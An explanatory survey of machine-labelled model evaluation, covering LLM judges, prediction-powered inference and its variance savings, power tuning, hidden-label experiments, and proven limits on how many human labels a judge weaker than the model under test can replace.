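# Where machine-labelled evaluation has been tested: tasks, metrics and model types

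## What machine-labelled evaluation is and how it is tested

Evaluators normally test a machine-learning model by comparing its outputs with trusted answers. Autoevaluation replaces most of those answers with labels from another machine. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, describe two steps: an AI system labels a large pool of unlabelled items, and the evaluator then scores the model under test against those labels. Machine labels cost less than trusted ones, but if the labelling system errs consistently in one direction, a large number of labels will produce a precise but wrong score. Much of the research therefore combines many machine labels with a few trusted ones.

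A reference label is the trusted label for an item, which comes from a person, a laboratory measurement or a real-world trial. A machine label is a cheap label or score for the same item, produced by an annotator model. Researchers call the annotator model a judge when it is a language model scoring outputs.

### Why reference labels are scarce

For images, the reference label is usually a person's statement of what the picture shows. Benchmarks come with these labels, but a deployed classifier processes pictures that nobody has labelled. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, give the example of licence-plate recognition, where labelling is expensive and even a label for every car would not cover all the lighting and weather in which the cameras will be used. A machine label takes no extra work here, because the classifier already attaches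 a confidence to each answer. If it is 90% confident that a picture shows a terrier, Boyeau and colleagues count that picture as 0.9 of a correct answer, where a reference label would give 1 or 0.

Reference labels are harder to get in protein research. Biologists want models that predict the "fitness" of a mutated protein, roughly how well it still does its job, but measuring fitness takes slow, expensive laboratory work that scales poorly. In Boyeau and colleagues' protein test, the reference label is a laboratory measurement on a mutated piece of protein G, which binds antibodies. The machine label is the fitness that VESPA, a protein language model, predicts for the same mutation.

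For chatbots, the reference label is often a vote in which a person reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. The machine label is the choice made by a judge model such as GPT-4o-mini. Votes on everyday prompts are fairly easy to collect, but verdicts on professional work are harder. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI deliverables with those of human professionals on 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At nine comparisons per task, evaluating one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. Their automated grader is far cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

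Evaluating robots is even slower, because somebody has to reset the scene and log the outcome after each attempt, and a laboratory can run few attempts in parallel. Most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. In that paper, the reference label is the outcome of a physical trial, and the machine label is the outcome of simulating that trial with a 3D model of the same object in the same starting position.

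### Three ways to use machine labels

The simplest practice, which statisticians call imputation, is to trust the machine labels outright. It became common for chatbots after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong language models agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the routine that followed, in which researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, check that the model's agreement with the experts clears some threshold, then discard the expert ratings and report only the model's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) documents that published papers now run significance tests directly on such scores.

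An agreement rate shows how often a judge disagrees with people, but not whether it is too generous or too harsh. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 12 items in 100, so the agreement rate is 88%. It might be too generous on six and too harsh on six, which makes its overall pass rate exactly right, or too generous on all 12, which makes the pass rate 12 points too high. An average can also hide wide variation. Kim cites work on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

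A more careful practice uses the reference labels to correct the machine's average. In Kim's version, the machine judge rates every item, people rate a random subsample, and the aim is still to estimate the human ratings. Because the investigator chose the subsample, the chance that any item received a human rating is known exactly. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the best-known method of this kind.

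Finally, one can try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without any reference labels for that data. Deng and Zheng start from a set of labelled images and distort it in many ways, swapping backgrounds, rotating, and changing colours. Each distorted copy keeps its labels, so the classifier's accuracy on it is easy to compute. They then train a second model to predict accuracy from summary statistics of a whole image set, and apply it to a set without labels. For digits, they built 3,000 distorted sets. They named the problem AutoEval, the same name that Boyeau and colleagues later gave to the corrected approach, which makes the literature confusing to search. Unlike the corrected approach, prediction without new labels assumes that the new data resemble some of the distortions. If they do not, there are no reference labels to check the prediction against.

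### The corrected estimate

Suppose n items have both a reference label and a machine label, and N further items have only a machine label. Take the machine's average over the N items. On the n items, measure how far the machine's average sits above the reference average. Subtract that gap. In the notation of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, with f for the machine label and Y for the reference label:

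corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

The left-hand sum runs over the N items and the right-hand sum over the n items.

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 900 chatbot answers that no person has read. On another 100 answers, drawn at random from the same pool, the judge passes 80 and people pass 72. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the pool is 82 − 8 = 74%. Starting from the human pass rate of 72% gives the same result. The judge's pass rate was 2 points lower on those 100 answers than on the other 900, which suggests the 100 were slightly worse than average, and adding 2 points to 72% gives 74%.

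Whether the correction was worth the trouble depends on something the example has so far left out, namely how the disagreements fall on individual items. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N )

where Var is the variance. With N large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the n items. Here are two judges that both fit the example:

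| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, people fail | 10 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Judge fails, people pass | 2 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 80% |
| Corrected estimate | 74% ± 7.1 points | 74% ± 9.0 points |
| People's 100 labels alone | 72% ± 8.8 points | 72% ± 8.8 points |

Judge A narrows the interval, but Judge B leaves the evaluator slightly worse off than using no judge, even though its agreement rate sounds respectable. The formula above gives machine labels their full weight (λ = 1). *PPI++* (2023) refines it by choosing λ automatically so that poor labels count for less, which is called power tuning.

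The estimate is right on average even if neither judge is accurate, provided that the n items are drawn at random from the same population as the N items and the annotator did not learn from the n items' reference labels.

### Where the correction came from

Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) was an early test of it in language evaluation. The study collected about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written news summaries and of answers to search questions, and paid raters $0.15 per summary and $0.40 per answer. The machine labels came from automatic text metrics, several of which count the words an output shares with a reference answer. The correction removed the bias as intended, but it reduced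 the number of human judgments needed by only 7 to 13%.

Chaganty and colleagues traced the small gain to two causes. First, the metrics tracked human judgment poorly on single items. For one question-answering system the correlation was 0.31, and 56% of the distinct answers they examined were correct yet scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric that runs from 0 to 1. Second, the human judgments were so noisy that even a perfect metric would have reduced the number of labels needed by only about two thirds. Asking people to edit a summary until it was good, instead of rating it on a scale, cut that noise to a third. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a larger gain from the same metrics, so further improvement would have to come from better metrics and better questions for the raters.

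Better machine annotators became available within five years. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the correction from averages to medians and regression coefficients, for use on scientific data such as protein structures, galaxies and deforestation. Language-model judges became popular the same year. Boyeau and colleagues combined the correction with these judges in a 2024 preprint, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, which covered image classifiers, protein models and chatbots. They credit ARES, a 2023 system for evaluating models that answer from retrieved documents, with an earlier use of prediction-powered inference (PPI) for ranking.

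### The hidden-label experiment

Most of the evidence for corrected estimates comes from one design. It needs a dataset in which every item already has a reference label, and it runs like this:

1. Compute the true answer, for instance a classifier's accuracy, from all the reference labels.
2. Draw n items at random and keep their reference labels. Hide the reference labels of the other N.
3. Run the annotator model on every item.
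4. Compute the corrected estimate and its confidence interval. Compute the classical estimate too, from the n reference labels alone.
5. Compare both with the true answer, restore the hidden labels, and start again with a new random draw.

Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the draw 100 times for each dataset, and Boyeau and colleagues repeated it 250 times. One of the 2023 datasets contained 1.36 million galaxy images labelled by volunteers and was used to estimate the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms. The corrected method needed 189 reference labels to establish that this fraction exceeds a fifth, while the classical method needed 449. The experimenters also calculated intervals by treating all the machine labels as correct, and these intervals missed the true answer in every application they report.

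Studies of this design usually report three things. The first is error, typically the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true answer. It rises when estimates are consistently too high or too low, and when they vary from draw to draw.

Coverage is the share of repeated draws in which the confidence interval contains the true answer. Boyeau and colleagues use 90% intervals, so about 225 of their 250 should contain it. Chance alone moves that share by a couple of percentage points, so a reported 88% is not a concern, but 70% would be. Coverage means little without the interval's width because, as Badithela and colleagues point out, an interval from 0 to 1 always contains a success rate but gives no information about it.

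Effective sample size is the number of reference labels the classical method would need to match the precision of the corrected one. For judge A in the example above, it is about 155, from 100 real labels. An effective sample size 50% above n means that the evaluator could have matched the classical method's precision with a third fewer labels, not half. Chaganty and colleagues report the ratio of effective sample size to n as data efficiency.

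All three numbers come from a setting that favours the method. The experimenter draws the labelled items at random from one finished dataset, so the central assumption holds by construction. Good coverage therefore confirms that the mathematics works when its conditions are met, but not that they will be met elsewhere. Boyeau and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold when the labelled items are not a uniform random draw, or when labelled and unlabelled items come from different populations, and they derive separate estimators for some of those cases. Kim's convenience samples would violate the random-draw condition.

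Machine-labelled evaluation is most likely to fail on new models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects on which people decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The developers tuned the judge on four earlier models until its pass rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A hidden-label experiment on the four earlier models would have found little bias, and a correction measured on them would have subtracted almost nothing from the newer models' scores, which were more than 10 points too high. Fixing those scores would have required human verdicts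 on the newer models' own work.

The design also treats the dataset's reference labels as the truth, even if some are wrong. When Chaganty and colleagues had people check the official reference answers in their question-answering dataset, only 73.5% were judged correct. An experiment that hid and restored such answers would measure how well a method recovers the reference answers, including the wrong ones.

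Hidden-label experiments are also hard to run in the fields where saving labels matters most, because they need thousands of reference labels that those fields do not have. Badithela and colleagues could gather only about 120 objects for their physical robot trials, so to check coverage they had to use one simulator in place of the real world and a second, with different lighting, in place of the simulator.

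## What the theory guarantees, and for which metrics

Most metrics give each item a score, so let Y now stand for an item's score under its reference label and f for its score under its machine label. For accuracy, Y is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference label and 0 otherwise, and f is the same comparison with the machine label. With a weight λ on the machine scores, the corrected estimate is

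estimate = (λ/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − λf)

Setting λ = 1 gives back the earlier formula, and the sums run over the same items as there.

### Unbiasedness and variance

If the n items and the N items come from the same population, f has the same expected value in both groups. The left-hand term adds λ times that value and the right-hand term subtracts it, leaving the expected value of Y, which is the model's true score. This result doesn't depend on any facts about the model under test or the annotator. It holds for an image classifier, a protein model or a robot, and would hold even if the annotator labelled items at random.

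Rearranging the formula gives the other route from the chatbot example, which starts from the human average and adjusts it for an unusually hard or easy sample:

estimate = (average Y on the n items) + λ × (average f on the N items − average f on the n items)

How much this adjustment helps depends on the annotator. The two groups of items are independent, so their variances add:

variance = λ² Var(f)/N + Var(Y − λf)/n

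Since Var(Y − λf) = Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f), the whole expression is a quadratic in λ. Its lowest point is at

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f))

and substituting that value gives

lowest variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(n+N))

where ρ² is the squared correlation between Y and f. Reference labels alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the bracket is the share of the variance that remains. Dividing n by it gives the savings formula:

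effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² N/(n+N))

With n = 100 and N = 900, the effective sample size is about 122 at ρ² = 0.2, 156 at 0.4 and 217 at 0.6. At ρ² = 1 it is 1,000, the same as having reference labels for every item. A ρ² of 0.4 requires a correlation of about 0.63.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses a close approximation that is easier to interpret. For scores with a variance of 1, it puts the variance of the estimate at ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n. The part of the variation that the machine labels explain averages out over the N machine-labelled items, while the rest averages out over only the n reference-labelled items. The benefit of adding machine labels therefore soon levels off. With 1,000 reference labels and ρ² = 0.6, the effective sample size is about 2,170 for 10,000 machine labels and 2,460 for 100,000, and it cannot exceed 2,500. *Statistically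 Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports this plateau in a search experiment with 30 reference labels, where 3,000 machine-labelled queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000.

An evaluator planning a study has to guess ρ² before collecting any labels. Arawjo suggests taking it from an earlier validation of a similar judge, or calculating the savings for a range of plausible values. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for such calculations.

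### Power tuning

Power tuning means estimating λ* from the data and using it in place of 1. Here is its effect on the two judges from the earlier example, where people's 100 labels alone gave 72% ± 8.8 points:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 88% | 80% |
| ρ² | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Estimate with λ = 1 | 74% ± 7.1 points | 74% ± 9.0 points |
| Best λ | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Estimate with best λ | 73.4% ± 6.7 points | 72.9% ± 7.9 points |
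| Effective sample size with best λ | about 175 | about 125 |

Even Judge B narrows the interval when its labels are given roughly half weight. Without tuning, an annotator has to be quite accurate to help at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate that its error rate must be below 25% when half of all outcomes are passes. The limit falls to about 9.5% when only one outcome in ten is a pass, because there is less variation for the machine labels to explain.

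A consistently harsh or generous machine annotator saves as many human labels as it would without that bias, because adding a constant to f does not change its correlation with human scores. Neither does rescaling f, so people can score from 0 to 100 and the machine from 0 to 1. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that even a metric that runs opposite to human judgment saves labels, since λ* is then negative. An evaluator who restricts λ to between 0 and 1, as Boyeau and colleagues do, loses this saving.

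The proof of unbiasedness assumes a fixed λ, but evaluators usually estimate λ from the same n reference labels used for the correction. The guarantee that tuning never hurts therefore holds only for large samples. With 15 to 50 labels, the estimate of λ is noisy, and Arawjo warns that the tuned estimate can be worse than one from the reference labels alone.

He tried pulling the weight toward a fixed value. Pulling it toward 1 gave poor judges too much influence, and pulling it toward 0 wasted good ones. His solution lets the data choose the target:

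1. Estimate λ from the labelled items and limit it to between 0 and 1.
2. Resample the labelled items 800 times and estimate λ again each time.
3. Take as the target the share of resamples in which λ is at least 0.5.
4. Average the original estimate and the target, giving the original a weight of n/(n + 20).
5. Widen the confidence interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty in λ.

With 20 labels the original estimate and the target count equally, and with 180 labels the original has 90% of the weight.

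### Conditions and confidence intervals

The random sample has to cover everything the evaluator compares. When several systems answer the same questions, Arawjo's paired tests need a human label for every system's answer to each sampled question. Improving the judge's prompt requires a separate set of labels. Arawjo warns against improving the prompt after looking at the judge's disagreements with people on the labelled items, because the judge will then agree with people better on those items than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

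Intervals of the form "estimate ± 1.96 standard errors" are asymptotic. Their coverage approaches 95% as n and N grow, but it is not guaranteed for any particular n. They can fail when the judge happens to agree with people on every labelled item. A judge that errs on 5% of items has about a one-in-five chance of doing this on 30 labelled items. The measured error is then zero, and the interval is as narrow as if people had labelled the whole pool. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition to the labelled set, one on which the judge is slightly too generous and one on which it is slightly too harsh.

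Finite-sample intervals hold for every n but are wider than asymptotic ones. Boyeau and colleagues mention that their variance formula permits finite-sample intervals, but they use asymptotic ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for finite-sample intervals, assumes only that scores are independent and lie in a known range. For 100 pass-or-fail labels, it gives ± 13.6 points at the 95% level, whatever the pass rate. With corrected estimates at λ = 1, Y − f can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the range doubles and the interval grows to at least ± 27 points. Machine labels widen this interval however accurate they are, because the inequality ignores the observed variance. Inequalities that use the variance can recover the benefit of accurate machine labels, but they need more labels than the normal approximation does.

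Gao and colleagues offer a test that avoids the normal approximation. The classical version takes the difference between two systems' human scores on each item, flips the signs of those differences at random many times, and counts how often the flipped data favour one system as strongly as the real data did. They extend it to human and machine differences together. Their test requires both sets of differences to be symmetric around their averages. If one translation system is usually a little better than another but occasionally produces nonsense, the differences are skewed and do not meet this requirement.

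### Metrics that average over items

The derivation applies directly to any metric that is an average of per-item scores. Boyeau and colleagues list accuracy, squared error, absolute error and, for classifiers that attach several labels to one item, the share of attached labels that are correct. For these metrics, ρ² measures the correlation between scores, not between labels, so the annotator has to detect which items the model gets wrong. An annotator that makes the same mistakes as the model will mark those answers correct. This is why, for accuracy, an annotator weaker than the model under test can save at most half the labels.

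The extreme case is a model that labels its own test items. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) work this out for squared error in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. If the machine label is the model's own prediction, the model's machine-scored error is zero on every item, so the machine labels add nothing to the estimate, however good the model is. Accuracy has the same problem when the machine label is the model's top answer, because every answer is then scored as correct.

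Probabilities get around this. Boyeau and colleagues let the annotator give a distribution over possible labels and take f as the average of the metric under that distribution:

f = Σ (probability of label y) × (metric if the label were y)

For accuracy, this formula gives the classifier's confidence in its answer, as in the terrier example, and f now varies from item to item. For squared error, the same formula gives the squared distance between the prediction and the annotator's mean, plus the annotator's variance. A regression model that reports a different variance for each prediction could therefore serve as its own annotator.

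Zou and colleagues also prove that the best annotator for estimating an average is one that gives the expected score of each item, such as the probability that a human rater would pass an answer. Chance in the raters' verdicts limits even this annotator's ρ². If raters would pass half of all answers with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, an annotator that knew these probabilities exactly would reach ρ² = 0.64. With N = 900, it would make 100 human labels give about the same precision as 236 human labels alone.

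**Differences between two systems** can be estimated in the same way. For each item, Y becomes the difference between the systems' reference scores and f the difference between their machine scores. A metric that mostly tracks how hard a sentence is to translate can correlate well with human scores for each system but poorly with the differences between them, because the difficulty largely cancels when both systems translate the same sentence. Gao and colleagues therefore rate translation metrics by the squared correlation between differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A value of 0.4 means that the metric reduces the number of human labels needed by about 40% when N is much larger than n. If the systems worked on different sentences, the evaluator can correct each system's score separately and subtract. Which design is more efficient depends on how the scores vary together.

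A **correlation** is the average product of two variables once each is standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Boyeau and colleagues use this to evaluate a protein model by the correlation between its predictions and measured fitness. They obtain f by replacing the measurement in the product with the annotator's prediction. This method assumes that the mean and variance of the measurements are known, but in a new laboratory study the evaluator would have to estimate these as well.

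**Regression coefficients and quantiles** minimise an average loss, so the evaluator corrects that loss. The evaluator computes the average loss for each candidate value on the machine labels, corrects it with the n reference labels, and picks the value with the lowest corrected loss. Bradley-Terry scores, which rank chatbots from pairwise votes, work this way. For a median, the evaluator can equivalently estimate the share of items below each candidate value, which is an ordinary average, and pick the value where the corrected share reaches one half.

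### Ratios and the area under the curve

Many classifier metrics depend on the reference labels in a more complicated way. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, so without reference labels the evaluator does not know which items belong in the denominator. The false positive rate has the same problem with actual negatives. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so it is computed from pairs of items and has no per-item score.

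Zou and colleagues solve this with influence functions. For many estimators, the error in a large sample is close to an average of one number per item, which measures how far that item pushes the estimate up or down. For the true positive rate, a flagged positive pushes the estimate up, a missed positive pushes it down, and a negative has no effect. The evaluator does not need to calculate these numbers to get an estimate, only to choose the weight and the interval. The estimate itself takes three runs of the usual calculation:

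estimate = (metric from reference labels on n items) + weight × (metric from machine labels on all n + N items − metric from machine labels on the n items)

They prove that, in large samples and with the best weight, this is never less precise than using reference labels alone. Their variance formula is the one derived above, except that ρ² is the squared correlation between an item's influence under its reference label and its influence under its machine label. The same savings formula therefore applies.

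In their simulations, even machine labels made of random noise improved the estimates of the true and false positive rates, though not of the AUC. This is because the evaluator knows which items the classifier flagged, both in the pool and in the labelled sample. Even with meaningless labels, the calculation adjusts if the sample contains unusually many flagged items. Coverage in these simulations, which used n = 1,000, was close to its target.

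Zou and colleagues ran a test on real data from 6,497 Portuguese wines, measuring how well density separates red from white. They trained an annotator on 2,000 of the wines and kept between 20% and 30% of the colour labels on the rest. The standard errors of all three metrics fell by about half, a reduction that would otherwise take 3.5 to 4.4 times as many labels. The conditions were unusually favourable because the annotator had every chemical measurement and was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.996.

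Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, is easier to estimate than the other ratios. The evaluator knows which items the classifier flagged, so precision is a plain average over those items, though only their reference labels count towards the estimate. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate, and its denominator includes the number of actual positives. Zou and colleagues' theorem covers F1 because it is a smooth function of averages, but their experiments do not include it.

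### Top-k ranking scores

In search evaluation, people label documents, but a metric such as Precision@K, the share of relevant documents among the first K results, is calculated for each query. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) treats a search system's performance as an average over queries, so n is the number of queries that people have labelled, and ten labelled documents for one query add only one to n.

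Divekar adds a way to use a judge's probabilities. Calculating the expected metric in full would mean summing over every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant documents in the collection, and there are too many to compute. Only the first K results affect Precision@K, so he sums over their 2^K patterns, which is 16 for K = 4, and assumes that the documents' relevance is independent. Expected Precision@K can be calculated more easily as the average of the K probabilities, whether or not relevance is independent. If the judge gives four results probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected Precision@4 is 0.55.

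The patterns matter for scores that are not simple sums, such as the position of the first relevant result. Recall is harder still, because it depends on relevant documents that the system never retrieved. Divekar tested only Precision@K.

### Rank tests

Researchers often compare systems with tests that use the order of the scores and ignore their size. An item's rank depends on all the other items, so it changes when the evaluator looks at the labelled subset alone, and there is no fixed per-item score to correct. Arawjo's approach is to restate each test as a question about a probability that has the same meaning in a sample of any size:

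- The Mann-Whitney test compares two separate groups. It becomes a question about the chance that a random item from group A outscores a random item from group B, with ties counting half.
- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two systems on the same items. It becomes a question about the chance that the average of two randomly chosen differences is above zero.
- The Kruskal-Wallis test compares three or more groups. Its statistic is a combination of the Mann-Whitney probabilities for every pair of groups, so he corrects those.
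- The Friedman test ranks several systems within each item. Those ranks do not depend on other items, so he can correct their averages directly.

The correction then has the usual form. Suppose A beats B in 55% of pairs on the labelled items by human scores, and in 60% by the judge's scores. On the other items, A wins 64% of pairs by the judge's scores. With λ = 0.5, the corrected figure is 55 + 0.5 × (64 − 60) = 57%.

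The theory is weaker here than for averages, because the corrected statistics do not follow the exact distributions of the classical tests. Arawjo therefore uses approximations and checks them by simulation. The savings formula still works if ρ² is calculated from ranks instead of raw scores, but in his simulations that ρ² shrank slightly as the true difference between the groups grew.

### Metrics with a theorem but little testing

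Fairness is the clearest example of a metric that the theory covers but its proponents have not tested. Boyeau and colleagues propose estimating regression coefficients that relate a model's errors to sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, but they ran no experiment. Accuracy within each group is simpler because it is an average over the group's items, but estimating it requires reference labels from that group. A random sample of 100 items contains about five from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and Arawjo's software requires 15 before it reports anything, so the evaluator would have to sample each group separately.

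The real-data evidence for each form of metric is uneven:

| Metric | What has to correlate | Tests on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correctness of each answer | Image classifiers (Boyeau and colleagues) |
| Squared or absolute error | Size of each error | None by Boyeau and colleagues, who list both |
| Difference between systems | Score difference on each item | Six translation datasets (Gao and colleagues) |
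| Correlation | Product of prediction and measurement | Protein models (Boyeau and colleagues) |
| Regression coefficients, quantiles | Influence of each item | Scientific data (Angelopoulos and colleagues) |
| True and false positive rates, AUC | Influence of each item | One wine dataset (Zou and colleagues) |
| F1 | Influence of each item | None by Zou and colleagues |
| Precision@K | Precision for each query | Product search (Divekar) |
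| Rank tests | Ranks, or influence of each item | False-positive rates on four sets of judge scores (Arawjo) |
| Fairness coefficients | Influence of each item | None by Boyeau and colleagues, who propose them |

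## Why a judge weaker than the model saves at most half the labels

In the savings formula, the number of reference labels that machine labels can replace depends on ρ². For pass-or-fail scores, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores. Machine labels can then at most double the effective sample size, however many the evaluator adds. This limit matters most for the strongest new models, because there is usually no stronger model to judge them.

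### Describing a judge with three numbers

The result covers any evaluation in which each output passes or fails. An answer may be right or wrong, a response may win or lose against another model's, and a reply to a harmful prompt may be safe or unsafe. Three numbers describe how the judge's verdicts relate to the reference labels:

- b is the model's true score, the share of its outputs that deserve a pass.
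- p is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
- q is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails.

The agreement rate is bp + (1 − b)q. The judge's pass rate, m, includes false passes as well as correct ones:

m = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

Rearranging Dorner and colleagues' formula slightly, the squared correlation is

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (m(1 − m))

With unlimited machine labels, the savings formula puts the largest possible gain at 1/(1 − ρ²).

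Take a judge with p = q = 0.85. It agrees with the reference labels 85% of the time whatever the model's score, but the gain varies a great deal:

| Model's true score b | Judge's pass rate | ρ² | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.49 | 1.96-fold |
| 70% | 64% | 0.45 | 1.81-fold |
| 90% | 78% | 0.26 | 1.35-fold |
| 99% | 84% | 0.04 | 1.04-fold |

Suppose the model with b = 90% gives 1,000 answers. The judge correctly fails 85 of the 100 bad answers but also fails 135 of the 900 good ones, so only 39% of the answers it fails are bad. At b = 50%, 85% of the answers it fails are bad. The same judge therefore becomes less useful as models improve, and it is least useful when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests.

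### Where the limit comes from

Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI with the best λ, provided that the scores are pass-or-fail and the reference-labelled items are a random sample. Under those conditions, switching to another unbiased method would not save more labels. They use the Cramér-Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate from a given dataset. They calculated this minimum treating b, p and q as unknown, and found that it equals the variance of PPI with the best λ.

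The extra N items provide only one number, the judge's pass rate m. To get from m to b, the evaluator needs p and q, which can be estimated only from the n reference-labelled items. This proof of optimality holds for every combination of b, p and q, whereas Chaganty and colleagues' earlier proof covered only the worst case. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion for large samples in a different way. They also found that it holds only for pass-or-fail scores. When a judge gives ratings from 1 to 5, for instance, a method that learns the average human score for each rating can beat tuned PPI.

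The limit applies when the agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than b. Even a judge with a high agreement rate can meet this condition. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time, so the limit applies to any judge with an agreement rate from 50% to 90%.

Suppose the model gives 100 answers, 10 of them bad, and the judge makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it fails all 10 bad answers and makes its mistakes on 10 good ones. It then fails 20 answers, only half of which are bad. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a 1.8-fold gain. With one bad answer in 100 and one mistake, the gain is 1.98-fold, and it approaches 2 as b approaches 1.

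The formula for ρ² stays the same if passes and fails swap places, so an equivalent limit applies to hard benchmarks, where a judge that failed everything would agree with people most of the time. This limit applies to the judge for the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects. The judge's pass rate for GPT-5.5 was almost 12 points above the human graders' rate of 6.25%, so it agreed with them on at most about 88% of projects, while a judge that failed everything would have agreed on 93.75%. Even if the judge passed every project that people passed, ρ² would be only about 0.31 and the gain about 1.4-fold.

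### High agreement can mean no savings and wrong rankings

A judge can have a high agreement rate and save no labels. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good, and a judge passes 95% of answers at random. It agrees with people 90.5% of the time and its average score is right, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs (ρ² = 0). The evaluator does not know that the judge is unbiased, and checking this takes as many reference labels as measuring the model's score directly.

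Dorner and colleagues suggest reporting balanced agreement, the average of p and q, which is 50% for the random judge. When balanced agreement is at least 50%, ρ² is at most the smaller of p and q. A judge that catches only 20% of bad outputs therefore gives at most a 1.25-fold gain, however many good outputs it passes.

High agreement does not guarantee correct rankings either. At 95% agreement, a judge could score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, so only a gap of more than 10 points ensures the correct order. The best models often differ by a few points at most, so without further assumptions, ranking them reliably on uncorrected scores would take an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

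A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and it marks a model's answer as correct when it matches its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more:

| | True score | Matches where the judge is right | Matches where the judge is wrong | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
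| Model B | 90 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Each additional correct answer lowers a model's score by a point, because the model no longer shares the judge's mistake. Correcting the scores with reference labels would restore the right order, but the judge would save almost no labels, since ρ² is about 0.01 for both models. Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain in this situation never exceeds a factor of 1.125. They consider the situation realistic because better classifiers tend to correctly answer most of the questions that weaker ones do.

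With real models the effect is usually less extreme. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of questions correctly on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, scored the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024, the order changed substantially but did not fully reverse. A simulated judge that was right 60% of the time and made its mistakes at random kept the order almost intact. Errors disturb a ranking when they depend on which model the judge is scoring.

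Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two judges reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. For Mistral Large, p + q − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

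PPI++ with separate reference labels for each model restored the correct order, but it estimated Gemma 3's lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four confidence intervals did not contain the true value. These estimates come from one split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets, so they show how far off a single corrected comparison can be. They do not contradict the proof of unbiasedness, which concerns the average over many random draws.

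### Measured gains

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on three benchmarks. They used all the reference labels to calculate ρ² for each pair of judge and model, then converted it into the largest possible gain. They did not run full hidden-label experiments. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now far behind the best.

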